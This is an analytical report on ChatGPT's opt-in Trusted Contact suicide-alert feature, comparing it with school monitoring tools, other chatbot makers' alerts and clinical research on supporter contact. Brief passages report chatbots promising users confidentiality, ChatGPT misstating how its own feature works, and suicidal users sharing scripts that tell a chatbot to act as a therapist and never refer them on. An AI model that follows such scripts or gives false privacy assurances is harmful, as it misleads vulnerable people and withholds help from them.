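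The correct alerts may still have been very valuable. Lawrence officials say the technology detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If 50 of those came from the same ten months, they would be about 4% of the alerts. A school board member defended the system as a trade-off for the greater good, and a parent whose child was involved in one of those cases would probably agree.

Lawrence's error rate is public only because school officials recorded what each alert turned out to be and the Associated Press obtained the data through a public records request. Companies rarely publish such figures, and reporters can't use a records request to get them from OpenAI.

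The number of alerts also varies widely between districts. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10% of enrolment, according to The Seattle Times and The Associated Press' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 students, the school safety programme received nearly 500 alerts in four years, or roughly one a year for every 800 students.

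The figure from Polk County, Florida, probably covers only alerts serious enough to reach the district's safety officers, because the 80-fold gap between it and Vancouver's figure is too large to reflect how troubled the students are. A raw count of Trusted Contact alerts would be just as hard to interpret unless OpenAI also explained what its reviewers treat as serious.

At Vancouver's arts school, the share was about one in four. The school called in one student after she wrote a short story with mildly violent imagery. Students who write a lot of fiction may produce more text that the software misclassifies.

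### What happened to the students

The consequences of an alert depended heavily on how the recipient responded. A counsellor in Vancouver said that even a false alarm could give her a chance to meet a student and build a relationship. In Polk County, alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts, under a state law that allows compulsory mental health evaluations. Some of those students may have been in serious danger, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember the experience as traumatic and damaging.

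In the harshest case, which did not involve suicide, police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl in August 2023 after Gaggle flagged an offensive joke she had made to friends about killing Mexicans. She spent a night in jail, and her parents allege in a lawsuit that officers strip-searched her and wouldn't let them speak to her until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

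State law required the school to report threats of mass violence to the police. Gaggle's chief executive said the school hadn't used the software for its intended purpose of letting adults step in early. But neither Gaggle nor OpenAI can control what happens after it sends an alert.

A trusted contact is a safer person to alert in this respect. Neil, the brother in the earlier example, has no legal duty to report Ruth and can't hospitalize or jail her himself. He also knows her and can ask what she meant. But if he panics and calls the police, she faces the same danger.

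Alerts from school systems can be fast. A student in West Palm Beach, Florida, learned that her school had reacted about five minutes after two students typed something threatening about a teacher, even though they had deleted it. This is a single second-hand story, and it concerns violence rather than suicide, but it suggests that alerts don't technically need to take an hour.

Schools have also leaked what students wrote. The Seattle Times and The Associated Press' *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance* describes how reporters who made a records request received almost 3,500 sensitive student documents by mistake. Anyone with the link could read them without a password. If a Trusted Contact alert leaked, it would reveal that someone had discussed suicide but not what they had written, which further supports OpenAI's decision to withhold the chat.

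Current and former Lawrence students sued their district in 2025, alleging unconstitutional surveillance. The district asked a judge to dismiss the case, partly because it had stopped using Gaggle. Smith's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* reports that the district had replaced Gaggle with a product that does the same kind of monitoring. Students there cannot change the vendor or who receives the alerts, whereas an enrolled ChatGPT user can turn Trusted Contact off in Settings.

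### Alerts from other chatbot makers

Meta has the closest equivalent to ChatGPT's parental alerts. It first announced alerts for Instagram, which would tell supervising parents if a teenager repeatedly searched for suicide or self-harm terms within a short time (*New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support*, 2026). In July it extended the alerts to conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. They began in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to offer them to supervising parents worldwide by the end of 2026.

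For now, people check every Meta AI conversation that the software flags before an alert goes out. Meta says it is doing this while it improves its detection, so it may drop the human check later. If a teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent and accepts that some of these alerts will be unnecessary. OpenAI hasn't said how it handles ambiguous cases for adults.

For adults, Meta is taking a different approach from OpenAI. It is building a way to contact emergency services when anyone's conversation with Meta AI suggests an imminent risk of suicide. Once that is running, an adult who sends the same message to both chatbots could get a police visit because of Meta AI but no outside response from ChatGPT, unless she had enrolled in Trusted Contact.

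Google has concentrated on helplines. Its *An update on our mental health work* describes a panel in the Gemini chatbot that lets a user in crisis call, text or chat with a hotline with one touch, and stays available for the rest of the conversation. The user still has to make contact, as with ChatGPT's helplines. No large chatbot maker other than OpenAI appears to let adults name someone to alert.

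### The systems compared

| System | Consent | Recipient | Content shared | Known error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Contact | User and contact both agree | One adult the user chose | That the user discussed suicide in a worrying way | None published |
| ChatGPT parental alerts | Parent and teenager link accounts | The linked parent or guardian | Type of concern, but no chat | None published |
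| Meta AI parental alerts | Family uses Instagram's parental supervision | Supervising parent | That the teenager may be at risk; Meta hasn't given the full wording | None published |
| Instagram search alerts | Family uses Instagram's parental supervision | Supervising parent | That the teenager repeatedly searched for suicide or self-harm terms | None published |
| Facebook and Instagram referrals | No opt-in | Emergency services | Not published | None published |
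| Gaggle | School decides | School officials, who may involve the police | The flagged writing | Almost two-thirds of alerts were non-issues in one district |

Consent is less free in some rows than in others. A 13-year-old whose parents won't allow ChatGPT without linked accounts has technically agreed to the alerts, but with less choice than Ruth had when she chose Neil. Ruth's greater freedom also makes it easier for her to go without any protection.

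The Gaggle figure covers only mistaken alerts. Lawrence's officials could check each alert they received, but they had no list of the students in danger whom Gaggle had missed. None of these companies has published an estimate of the share of people at risk its system catches, so the system with the most false alarms may also catch the most people at risk.

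## Clinical studies: does contact from a trusted person reduce suicide risk

OpenAI bases its case for alerts on the protective effect of social connection. In its launch post, the company quoted Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, as saying that choosing a trusted person in advance can make it easier to reach out.

This reasoning combines three claims:

- People with close ties are less likely to die by suicide.
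- People at risk do better if they name supporters in advance.
- A check-in prompted by an alert helps someone in a crisis.

Each of these needs its own evidence. Suppose Ruth, the invented user in the earlier example, is safer because she has a brother like Neil. She had that protection before she named him in Settings, so studies would still need to show what the alert adds.

### Close ties and suicide

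Good evidence links close social ties to a lower rate of suicide. Tsai, Lucas and colleagues (2014) followed 34,901 American men aged 40 to 75 for 24 years, during which 147 died by suicide. They scored each man's social ties by marriage, contact with friends and relatives, and membership of religious and other groups. After adjustment for other differences, the best-connected men died by suicide at about 41% of the rate of the most isolated.

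Some of that gap may have other causes, such as depression, which can both drive friends away and raise the risk of suicide. The study also can't show how one unexpected call from a friend would affect that risk.

### Teenagers who chose their supporters

The Youth-Nominated Support Team (YST) programme comes closest to testing whether naming supporters helps. Between 2002 and 2005, researchers at two American psychiatric hospitals enrolled 448 patients aged 13 to 17 who had recently attempted suicide or had serious suicidal thoughts. They randomly assigned 223 to the programme plus usual treatment and 225 to usual treatment alone.

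The teenagers in the programme chose an average of 3.4 adults each from their family, school or community. Mental health professionals spent about an hour teaching those adults about the teenager's problems, treatment and warning signs, and phoned them every week for three months, according to CrimeSolutions' *Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II (YST-II)*, an entry in a US government database of programmes. The professionals also urged the adults to contact the teenager weekly.

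The first results, in *Youth-Nominated Support Team–Version II for suicidal adolescents*, showed that the programme had no lasting effect on suicidal thoughts and no effect on attempts. Suicidal thoughts did fall faster during the first six weeks among teenagers who had attempted suicide more than once. *Youth-Nominated Support Team for suicidal adolescents (Version 1)* had tested an earlier version on 289 teenagers and found no overall effect on suicidal thoughts or attempts.

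In *Association of the Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention for Suicidal Adolescents*, King, Arango and colleagues searched national death records 11 to 14 years after the patients had been in hospital and found 13 deaths in the usual-treatment group and 2 in the programme group. The death rate was 6.6 times as high without the programme, although the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.5 to 29.

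Only four of those 15 deaths were confirmed suicides, three in the usual-treatment group and one in the programme group. That difference could easily be due to chance. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for the Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II Program* (2019) attributes eight of the others, all in the usual-treatment group, to drug overdoses. Some of these may have been suicides that officials didn't recognise, but it's impossible to tell from the records how many.

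The researchers also hadn't named deaths as a main outcome in advance. They measured many outcomes, which made it more likely that at least one would differ by chance. Three more deaths in the programme group would have made the result statistically insignificant. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, considered the trial well conducted but warned that the result could be a false positive and called for the trial to be repeated.

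If the effect is real, treatment may explain it better than companionship does. In the year after their hospital stay, teenagers in the programme attended more therapy sessions than the others (26.2 against 22.5 on average) and were twice as likely to have outpatient treatment for drugs or alcohol (12.1% against 6.0%). The adults' job included encouraging them to stick with treatment. Most of the deaths in the other group were overdoses, so the programme could plausibly have saved lives through drug treatment. A friend who responds to an alert with one phone call is much less likely than those adults to keep someone in treatment for a year.

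The result also differs from other research on young people. *Mortality in adolescents after therapeutic intervention for self‐harm*, a review of 24 trials with 3,470 participants, found no statistically significant difference in the risk of dying between those who received therapy (6 deaths) and those who didn't (15 deaths).

### Safety plans and follow-up calls

For adults, the closest thing to naming a supporter is a safety plan, which a patient and a clinician write together. Besides people to turn to for distraction or help, the plan lists warning signs, ways of coping, professional contacts and steps to make the patient's surroundings safer.

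Stanley and colleagues (2018) studied safety planning at emergency departments for American veterans. At five hospitals, staff made safety plans with suicidal patients and phoned them after they went home. At four others, patients received usual care. Over the next six months, 3.0% of the 1,186 patients who received plans and calls showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% of the 454 who received usual care. The patients with plans and calls also had about twice the odds of attending an outpatient mental health appointment.

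Stanley and colleagues compared hospitals without assigning patients at random, so part of the difference could come from the hospitals' staff or patients. A November 2025 review, *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk*, wrongly calls the study a randomised trial. It also quotes a pooled estimate that safety planning cuts adults' risk of suicidal behaviour by 43% (relative risk 0.57, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.80), so the finding doesn't depend on one study.

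Results for young people are weaker. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) pooled five studies and found no association between safety planning and fewer suicidal thoughts, attempts or returns to hospital. The studies had 36 to 250 participants each, so they could have missed a real benefit. Only two of the five reported that the plan listed people to contact, so together they are a poor test of whether naming a supporter helps.

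In ED-SAFE, another emergency-department study, staff made up to seven calls to each patient over a year and up to four to a partner or other close person the patient had named, according to the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Preventing Suicide in the Emergency Department*. The calls covered safety planning, treatment and solving problems together.

The ED-SAFE study compared three successive phases: usual care, screening every patient for suicide risk, and screening plus the extra help. The rate of suicide attempts was 28% lower in the last phase than under usual care, a result on the edge of statistical significance (rate ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.00). Screening alone found more people at risk but didn't reduce attempts (rate ratio 1.00).

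That is a warning for Trusted Contact, since OpenAI only identifies the person at risk and alerts someone. The result with extra help is more encouraging, but patients also received a safety plan and their own calls from staff, so the study can't show how much, if anything, the calls to the chosen person contributed.

### Caring messages and a single phone call

Caring contacts are short, supportive messages that staff send at intervals after a crisis, without asking the recipient to do anything. In *Caring contacts for suicide prevention*, Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues trace them to a 1976 study by Jerome Motto and call them one of the few strategies shown to prevent suicide deaths. A recent trial protocol, *Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention*, describes messages that continue for one to two years.

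Later results are mixed. According to a Penn State review of programmes for military families, some studies found more repeated self-harm among people who received the messages. In a trial with American soldiers and marines, the messages had no significant effect on the main outcomes of current suicidal thoughts and incidents of suicide risk, but fewer recipients attempted suicide during the study.

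The newest meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026), covers a wider group of short programmes for adults who had attempted suicide. It includes 36 randomised trials with 9,552 participants. Across the 23 trials that measured further attempts, the odds of another attempt were 28% lower with the extra help (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). If 20% of patients would otherwise have made another attempt, that would cut the figure to about 15%. Suicidal thoughts also fell slightly, but this benefit faded over time.

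The result for attempts is in some doubt. When Homan and colleagues adjusted for unfavourable trials that might be missing, the odds ratio moved to 0.84 and was no longer statistically significant. They gave this adjustment little weight because it is unreliable when trials differ as much as these did. *Interventions for People Who Have Attempted Suicide and Their Family Members* (Gore, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also found that care after an attempt reduced further attempts.

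The average is a poor guide to the effect of a phone call or message alone, because nearly half of the 36 trials tested short courses of therapy and only 11 tested remote contacts such as calls, letters and cards. Homan and colleagues didn't calculate a separate effect of remote contacts on attempts, but they marked seven of the 11 trials as not effective. This count is a reason to be cautious about remote contacts, but it doesn't show that they don't work, because small trials can miss real effects and one of the seven compared phone calls with in-person visits.

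One of the 11, Vaiva and colleagues (2006), tested something unusually close to a single check-in. Psychiatrists phoned patients once, either one month or three months after a suicide attempt. Patients reached at one month were less likely to make another attempt, but there was no clear benefit among everyone the psychiatrists had planned to call at that point. The call may have helped only the people who answered, or those people may already have been doing better.

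Researchers don't know why caring messages work when they do. Law, Rogers and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Piloting an ecological momentary assessment block design to examine suicide outcomes* that an unrequested message may help people feel that they matter to others and are less of a burden. Their study had 30 participants and no comparison group, so it couldn't test this. A call from Neil might have the same effect. But caring messages arrive on a schedule regardless of what the recipient has said, whereas Ruth would know that Neil was calling because software had flagged her conversation.

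### What an alert leaves out

| Programme | Professional involvement | Preparation for the friend or relative | Contact | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YST | Staff taught and phoned the chosen adults | About an hour of teaching, then weekly calls | Weekly for three months | Aged 13 to 17, after psychiatric hospital |
| Safety planning (Stanley and colleagues) | Staff wrote the plan with the patient and followed up | None required | Several calls from staff | Adult veterans at emergency departments |
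| ED-SAFE | Staff phoned the patient and the chosen person | Up to four calls with staff | Up to seven calls to the patient in a year | Adults at emergency departments |
| Caring contacts | Staff write the messages and may answer replies | None, because staff make the contact | Repeated, often for a year or more | Mostly people who have had crisis or mental health care |
| Trusted Contact | A reviewer confirms the concern | A help page | One alert per confirmed concern; the rest is up to the contact | Any adult who enrols |

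Most of these differences are reasons to expect less from Trusted Contact than from the tested programmes. In those programmes, professionals either contacted the person at risk or supported the people who did, and continued for weeks or months, whereas Trusted Contact sends Neil a message and a link.

Trusted Contact may also have two advantages. It can involve someone within hours of an alarming conversation, whereas a monthly letter arrives on a fixed schedule. Neil also knows Ruth far better than a hospital employee would, and he can go to her flat. Both could matter a great deal in a crisis, but none of these trials tested them.

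Training the contact might not help much. *Effects of gatekeeper trainings from the Austrian national suicide prevention program* followed people who had taken a course in recognising and helping someone at risk. Afterwards, they were slightly more likely to ask about suicide when they saw warning signs. The share who referred suicidal people appropriately rose from 56% to 68%, which could be due to chance. If a course changes behaviour that little, a help page probably changes it less. But the trained people had to notice the warning signs themselves, while Neil learns from the alert whom to call and why.

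### Is it safe to ask about suicide?

OpenAI tells contacts that asking about suicide doesn't increase suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and reviews of the research support this. None of the studies reviewed in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (2014) found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who were asked. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) combined 13 articles and found no significant harm.

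Cappelli, Polihronis and Cloutier reached the same result in *What's the harm in asking?* but stated it more cautiously. They reviewed 17 studies and pooled eight that compared people who had been asked about suicide with people who hadn't. Asking had no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-harm or distress. They wanted more trials with a low risk of bias before drawing a firm conclusion, so OpenAI's "research shows" is a little too confident.

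In most of this research, the questions are also asked by clinicians and researchers, who often use a questionnaire or a prepared interview. A frightened friend or relative may ask in a way that sounds like an accusation. The editorial *How to Ask About Suicide?* accepted that asking is safe but argued that the best way to ask still needed research.

OpenAI's advice is still sound. If Neil avoids asking Ruth about suicide because he fears giving her the idea, he loses his best chance of learning whether she needs help tonight.

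### Ways an alert could do harm

Feeling like a burden is one of the most worrying possibilities because it is closely tied to suicidal thoughts. Law and colleagues report that research has consistently linked suicidal thoughts more strongly to feeling like a burden than to feeling that one doesn't belong. Not wanting to burden others was also the most common reason for turning to AI in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey. If Neil leaves work early and drives for two hours, Ruth may take it as proof that she is a burden or that she isn't, probably depending on how he behaves when he arrives.

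Fear of an alert could lead users to hide what they feel. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from no-suicide contracts, in which patients promised a clinician that they wouldn't attempt suicide. *Safety Planning*, a paper on preparing patients to leave psychiatric hospital, says there is no evidence that these contracts work and warns that patients may conceal suicidal thoughts to avoid disappointing the clinician. Trusted Contact doesn't ask for a promise, but it gives users a similar reason to hide such thoughts.

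The YST trial is somewhat reassuring about safety. The first results showed no negative effects, and King and colleagues report that no patients had to leave the programme because of harm. But the trial's staff worked with each family and spoke to the chosen adults every week, so they had a chance to notice an unsuitable one. OpenAI asks users to choose someone they trust but has no comparable way to check.

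A user with a controlling partner might be pressured into naming that partner as the trusted contact. The partner would then learn from an alert that the user had discussed suicide, and could use this to restrict the user further or to fight for custody of their children. Partner abuse is a known risk factor for suicide attempts, so this problem may be more common among people who trigger alerts than among users in general. OpenAI could reduce the danger by asking users privately about their safety during set-up and again before sending an alert.

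Less is known about the strain on contacts. The outcomes CrimeSolutions lists for YST all concern the teenagers, not the adults who took on the difficult job of supporting them. Those adults could talk to a professional each week, but Neil may be alone when he gets the message at midnight, unsure whether to call the police.

The worst outcome for a contact is that the user dies after the contact misses or misjudges an alert. Pitman and colleagues (2016) surveyed 3,432 young adults at British universities who had experienced the sudden death of someone close to them. Those bereaved by suicide were more likely to have attempted suicide since the loss than those bereaved by sudden natural causes (odds ratio 1.65). Neil would face that risk whether or not he had received an alert, but the alert could add guilt. OpenAI's assurance that he wasn't responsible might not comfort him much. A follow-up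 message offering contacts support would cost the company little.

### A trial that could test alerts

None of these studies measured what happens after a chatbot prompts an alert to a friend, and OpenAI hasn't published any such results. A randomised trial could do it. Researchers could recruit adults who use ChatGPT, have recently been to an emergency department in a suicidal crisis, and have someone they would be willing to name. Everyone would receive usual care and a safety plan, and the researchers would assign them at random to one of three groups:

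- The first group would use ChatGPT without Trusted Contact.
- The second would choose a contact and talk with them about what would help. ChatGPT would suggest calling that person during worrying conversations but would never send an alert.
- The third would do the same, and OpenAI would also send alerts.

Comparing the first two groups would show whether naming a supporter helps, and comparing the last two would show what the alert adds. A trial of Trusted Contact against nothing could not separate these effects. Withholding alerts from two groups would be uncomfortable, but those participants would have the same protection as the many ChatGPT users who haven't enrolled. An independent board could stop the trial early if one group did clearly better or worse.

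Suicide attempts over the following year would be the most important outcome, but detecting an effect on them would take a very large trial. If 20% of participants without alerts attempted suicide during the year, and alerts prevented one attempt in ten, the rate would fall to 18%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 6,000 people in each of the three groups. The total of 18,000 is nearly twice the number of participants in all 36 trials that Homan and colleagues reviewed.

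A smaller trial could start by measuring earlier steps, such as whether the contact reached the person within a few hours and whether suicidal thoughts eased over the next few days. Law and colleagues sent participants short phone surveys three times a day for one week a month. That schedule would miss most alerts, so the trial would need extra surveys in all three groups whenever the system flagged a conversation. But the surveys are also a kind of check-in and might help participants enough to make the alerts look less useful than they are.

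The researchers should also follow up with the contacts. They could ask users and contacts separately about quarrels, police visits, lost sleep and whether they would sign up again. If alerts slightly reduced suicide attempts but ended many friendships, users would want to know that before choosing a contact.

OpenAI might prefer a cheaper experiment, inviting a random selection of all users to enrol. That would work well for studying enrolment but badly for studying suicide attempts. If about 0.9% of users attempt suicide in a year, roughly the rate for American adults, and the invitation raised enrolment from 1% to 6%, OpenAI would need around 70 million users in each group to detect a 10% reduction in attempts among those enrolled. It has enough users, but it wouldn't know which of them had attempted suicide.

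The company could test whether contacts reach the person sooner when told the time of the conversation, without withholding an alert from anyone. It could randomly send each contact either the current message or one that also gives the time, then ask a few days later how soon they had reached the person.

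## Judgements of suicide-prevention experts and people with suicidal thoughts

Trusted Contact has not been tested in a trial, so the best guide to who will enrol and how they will react to an alert is the judgement of clinicians and people who have been suicidal. Most who have commented like the idea of choosing a contact in advance, but they disagree about who will do it and whether a friend is the right person to ask for help.

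### Two supporters with ties to OpenAI

OpenAI quoted two supporters in its launch post, and both had a connection to the company. Arthur Evans heads the American Psychological Association, which OpenAI says it worked closely with. Munmun De Choudhury, a professor of interactive computing at Georgia Tech, sits on OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI.

Evans linked the benefit of naming someone in advance to preserving people's choice and autonomy. De Choudhury called the feature "a step forward to human empowerment". Neither claimed that the software picks the right conversations or that alerts prevent suicides. OpenAI also drew on a network of more than 260 physicians, but didn't report in its post what they recommended or whether any objected.

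OpenAI chose which expert statements to publish, so outside experts are a better guide to the feature's weaknesses. Experts who advise a company can still be right, though, and the association's staff do criticise chatbots. Vaile Wright, one of its senior directors, warned in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) that chatbots' safety guardrails can "start to fail".

### Wilcox: a friend is not a trained counsellor

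Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins University's school of public health, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer Trusted Contact to all users before they are in an emergency. In Chatterjee's *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (2026), Wilcox called the feature a small step in the right direction but objected that it puts the responsibility back on the user. Wilcox would prefer counsellors from 988, the US crisis line, to join a conversation as soon as the user starts talking about suicide or self-harm.

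Her reason is that someone who intends to die needs a person trained to assess the risk and able to get them into care, and most friends can do neither. A counsellor who joined the chat could also immediately ask whether the person has a suicide plan, while a trusted contact might not see the alert until morning.

Two other specialists make similar proposals. Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker who has been suicidal herself, runs the website Speaking of Suicide. In the site's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), she says AI companies should hire permanent teams of mental health professionals to take over when a user intends to act soon. Ursula Whiteside is a psychologist who has also had suicidal thoughts. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025), an interview with the psychiatrist Allen Frances, she argues that chatbot companies should help fund crisis services so that crisis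 staff can take direct handovers.

People at risk are divided about being connected to a human immediately. When Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible replies to a suicidal user, 21.8% ranked this one first and 24.8% ranked it last. If participants had ranked the replies at random, each figure would have been about 17%.

About one in five participants (21.3%) had turned to AI partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and worried that going into hospital would leave him with nobody to watch him. A counsellor joining the chat could confirm that fear, whereas a friend might come over and sit with the husband. OpenAI could let users choose in advance which kind of help they want first.

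### Whiteside's test and her focus groups

Whiteside, a psychologist, runs Now Matters Now, a nonprofit that holds peer support groups for people who have suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt. She tried the set-up steps for NPR and thought they might have been harder to follow if she had been very upset.

Her description of a crisis in the interview with Frances explains why. Suicidal thinking narrows attention to escaping the pain, and people find it hard to remember that they have coped before. They also don't realise that the urge may be much weaker in a few days or even hours. Someone in that state would struggle to open a settings menu, decide whom to trust and wait for an answer.

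Earlier in 2026, Whiteside and her colleagues held focus groups with members of the support groups, many of whom occasionally use chatbots alongside human support. The members wanted to be able to set up a trusted contact while they were thinking clearly. This is the most direct evidence that some people who have been suicidal would welcome such a feature.

It is less clear that the members wanted alerts. Whiteside described the contact as somebody they "could reach out to" when suicidal thoughts became overwhelming, which sounds as if the members would make the call themselves. The members had already chosen to talk about suicide with other people. Whiteside expects Trusted Contact to suit people like them especially well, because they know how much human connection can help in a crisis.

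Other research supports the part of the feature that encourages users to contact someone themselves. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis and interviewed 16 mental health experts. The users had often turned to AI because they couldn't get professional help or feared burdening others, while the experts considered human connection essential. The paper concluded that a chatbot should leave users readier to take a positive step and less likely to take a harmful one. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes rival chatbots.

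Samaritans, the British suicide-prevention charity, gives similar advice about chatbots in general. It suggests using them to prepare what to say to someone you trust, but warns that they can't replace human connection in a crisis.

### Lockman: people who have told nobody

Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, is more doubtful that people will enrol. She told NPR that people who have never opened up about suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to sign up at a chatbot's suggestion. People who are seriously thinking about suicide often believe that other people would be better off without them, and to enrol they have to ask one of those people for a favour.

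*Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults*, a Dutch study, identified 719 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, 48% of whom had not disclosed them. Lonely people were more likely to have kept quiet (odds ratio 1.29), and some of them may have had nobody to name as a trusted contact. People with frequent suicidal thoughts (0.48) or severe distress (0.63) were less likely to have done so. At least among people willing to answer a survey, then, those who stay silent are not always the ones in the worst state.

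Sophie Rottenberg, 29, died by suicide in February 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. Her mother, Laura Reiley, told NPR that Rottenberg's parents, best friend and therapist had not known how much danger she was in. An alert might have warned one of them. But alerts are optional, and someone who hid her thoughts from people that close might never have named any of them as a contact.

Reiley doesn't believe that ChatGPT caused her daughter's death, but she thinks that without it, her daughter's distress would have come out more in her relationships with other people, and her daughter might still be alive. Freedenthal considers it unfair to blame ChatGPT for the secrecy, because people hid suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed, as she did at 25.

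People can also be wrong to believe they are a burden. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and how good helpers would feel about it. Those experiments weren't about suicidal crises, but they suggest a possible benefit of enrolling. If a woman invites her brother to be her contact and he accepts warmly, she has some evidence against the belief months before she may need it. There is also a risk, because letting the invitation lapse may strengthen her belief that she is a burden.

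Lockman also says a chatbot can't replicate the way a trained clinician and a patient work out together who the contacts should be. That is probably right, but a user who is in therapy could choose a contact with their therapist, who could then watch them enter the details. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 49% of participants were in therapy. Lockman still calls the feature "another opportunity" to provide human support.

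### Two psychiatrists on consent and nuance

Two Indian psychiatrists compared the feature with clinical practice in NDTV's coverage of the launch. Samir Parikh of Fortis Healthcare said that a therapist judges when and how to involve someone else, ideally always with consent. Nimesh Desai, a former director of the psychiatric institute IHBAS, questioned whether an algorithm could capture the nuances of a person's thinking.

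OpenAI partly meets Parikh's standard, because users agree to alerts when they enrol. It meets the standard less well in how it involves the contact. A therapist can tell a nervous mother less than they would tell a calm brother, or invite either to a session, but OpenAI sends contacts a standard message.

Human review is OpenAI's answer to Desai, and its value depends on who the reviewers are. NDTV hoped that a team probably based in Silicon Valley would understand Indian and other cultural nuances. OpenAI could check this by having clinicians in several countries independently judge a sample of cases, if the users agreed.

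### Would users say less?

Freedenthal raised the privacy objection more than eight months before the launch. She predicted in *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025) that if ChatGPT started notifying the police, hotline staff or other people, "far fewer suicidal people will confide in it".

Many people confide in a chatbot because nobody else will find out. One of Freedenthal's readers, who had lost her partner to suicide, credited ChatGPT with saving her life. She valued being able to say she was suicidal without anyone calling the police or alerting others, and she might have typed nothing if she had expected an alert.

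People with the most serious suicidal thoughts may have the most to lose by admitting them, so they could be the first to stop mentioning them. Some would play down what they felt, and others would leave, like the reader who said he would switch to a privacy-focused chatbot or run one on his own computer. No reviewer would see his messages there, and the chatbot might not suggest a crisis line. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature can alert a trusted contact* also raised the possibility that those most at risk would find workarounds. OpenAI might then see fewer alarming conversations and think its users were safer, even though the people in most danger had gone elsewhere.

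Research on therapy supports this fear. *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a study of psychotherapy clients in which 70% of those who had concealed suicidal thoughts feared practical consequences, mainly being hospitalized against their will. Nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were reduced. In *Non-disclosing youth*, young people most often chose doubts about confidentiality as their reason for not telling a mental health professional (25.9%).

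Not knowing the reporting rules can keep people quiet. One student in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* held back from a university counsellor partly because they were away from home and unsure of the state's reporting laws. ChatGPT users face a similar uncertainty because OpenAI hasn't published its threshold for alerting a trusted contact.

These patients and students mostly feared hospital or the authorities. A call from a sister is much milder, so fewer people should hide suicidal thoughts for fear of one. But another of Freedenthal's readers wrote that his family started calling the police on him after he talked to them about feeling suicidal, so he would have little reason to see an alert to a relative as milder.

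Whiteside told Frances that suicidal people share scripts online that instruct a chatbot to act as a therapist and not refer the user to anyone else. Nearly half the participants in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey said a chatbot had promised them confidentiality, and 69.9% of those who gave an opinion on such promises thought chatbots should make them.

Of the same participants, 73.7% of those whose chatbot had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer approved of the suggestion, and 2.3% disapproved. Participants rated openness about the limits of privacy second among seven qualities they might want in a chatbot's replies, behind honesty about uncertainty. A clear explanation of when alerts go out might therefore preserve more trust than a vague one.

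None of this research measured whether people write differently when alerts are possible, and whether alerts do more good than harm depends heavily on how many do. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 enrolled users at risk would all write openly if there were no alerts, and that alerts bring useful help to one in five of those who still write openly. If 10% went quiet, alerts would help 180 people, and 100 would lose whatever they gained from confiding. Alerts would still do more good than harm unless the average harm from going quiet was more than 1.8 times the average benefit to a person helped. If 40% went quiet, alerts would help 120 people and 400 would lose out, so alerts would do more harm than good if that ratio was above 0.3.

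### The reply that nobody has to enrol

OpenAI's best reply is that the feature is voluntary. NDTV overlooked this when it suggested that ChatGPT had become a "mandatory reporter", and Freedenthal was writing about a system that might report any suicidal user. The reader who valued being able to talk to ChatGPT without anyone being alerted could still do so by not enrolling, and so could most of the people who would otherwise stop telling it about their suicidal thoughts.

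Making alerts optional answers most of the privacy objection, but some users may not know that they are optional. Someone who sees a headline about ChatGPT alerting families may assume that it will alert theirs. They can't rely on ChatGPT to correct them, since NPR found that it could be wrong about the feature. OpenAI could reduce the problem by telling users who mention suicide whether they have a trusted contact and, if they don't, that it won't alert a friend or relative.

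A user can also consent to a trusted contact and later regret it. She can remove the contact at any time, so her wishes during a crisis can override the ones she had when she enrolled. This protects her freedom, but it weakens the main advantage of choosing in advance, which is that she decides while thinking clearly.

OpenAI could also let users choose, when enrolling, to have the removal of a contact take effect only after 24 hours. Some people would welcome this protection against removing their contact during a crisis. Others would feel trapped by the delay and never sign up if it were required, so it would have to be optional.

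### Disagreements that data could settle

| Question | Views | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do alerts make users less open? | Freedenthal expected reporting in general to do so | Randomly turn alerts on or off for willing volunteers and compare what they disclose |
| Will people who feel like a burden enrol? | Lockman is doubtful; Whiteside's focus groups liked the idea, but their members already seek support | Measure that feeling in people offered the feature, then see who signs up |
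| Does confiding in ChatGPT replace confiding in people? | Reiley thinks it did for her daughter; Freedenthal points out that such secrecy is much older | Follow similar people with and without chatbot use over time |
| Does a trained counsellor help more than a friend? | Wilcox would prefer a counsellor | Compare the two among people willing to accept either |

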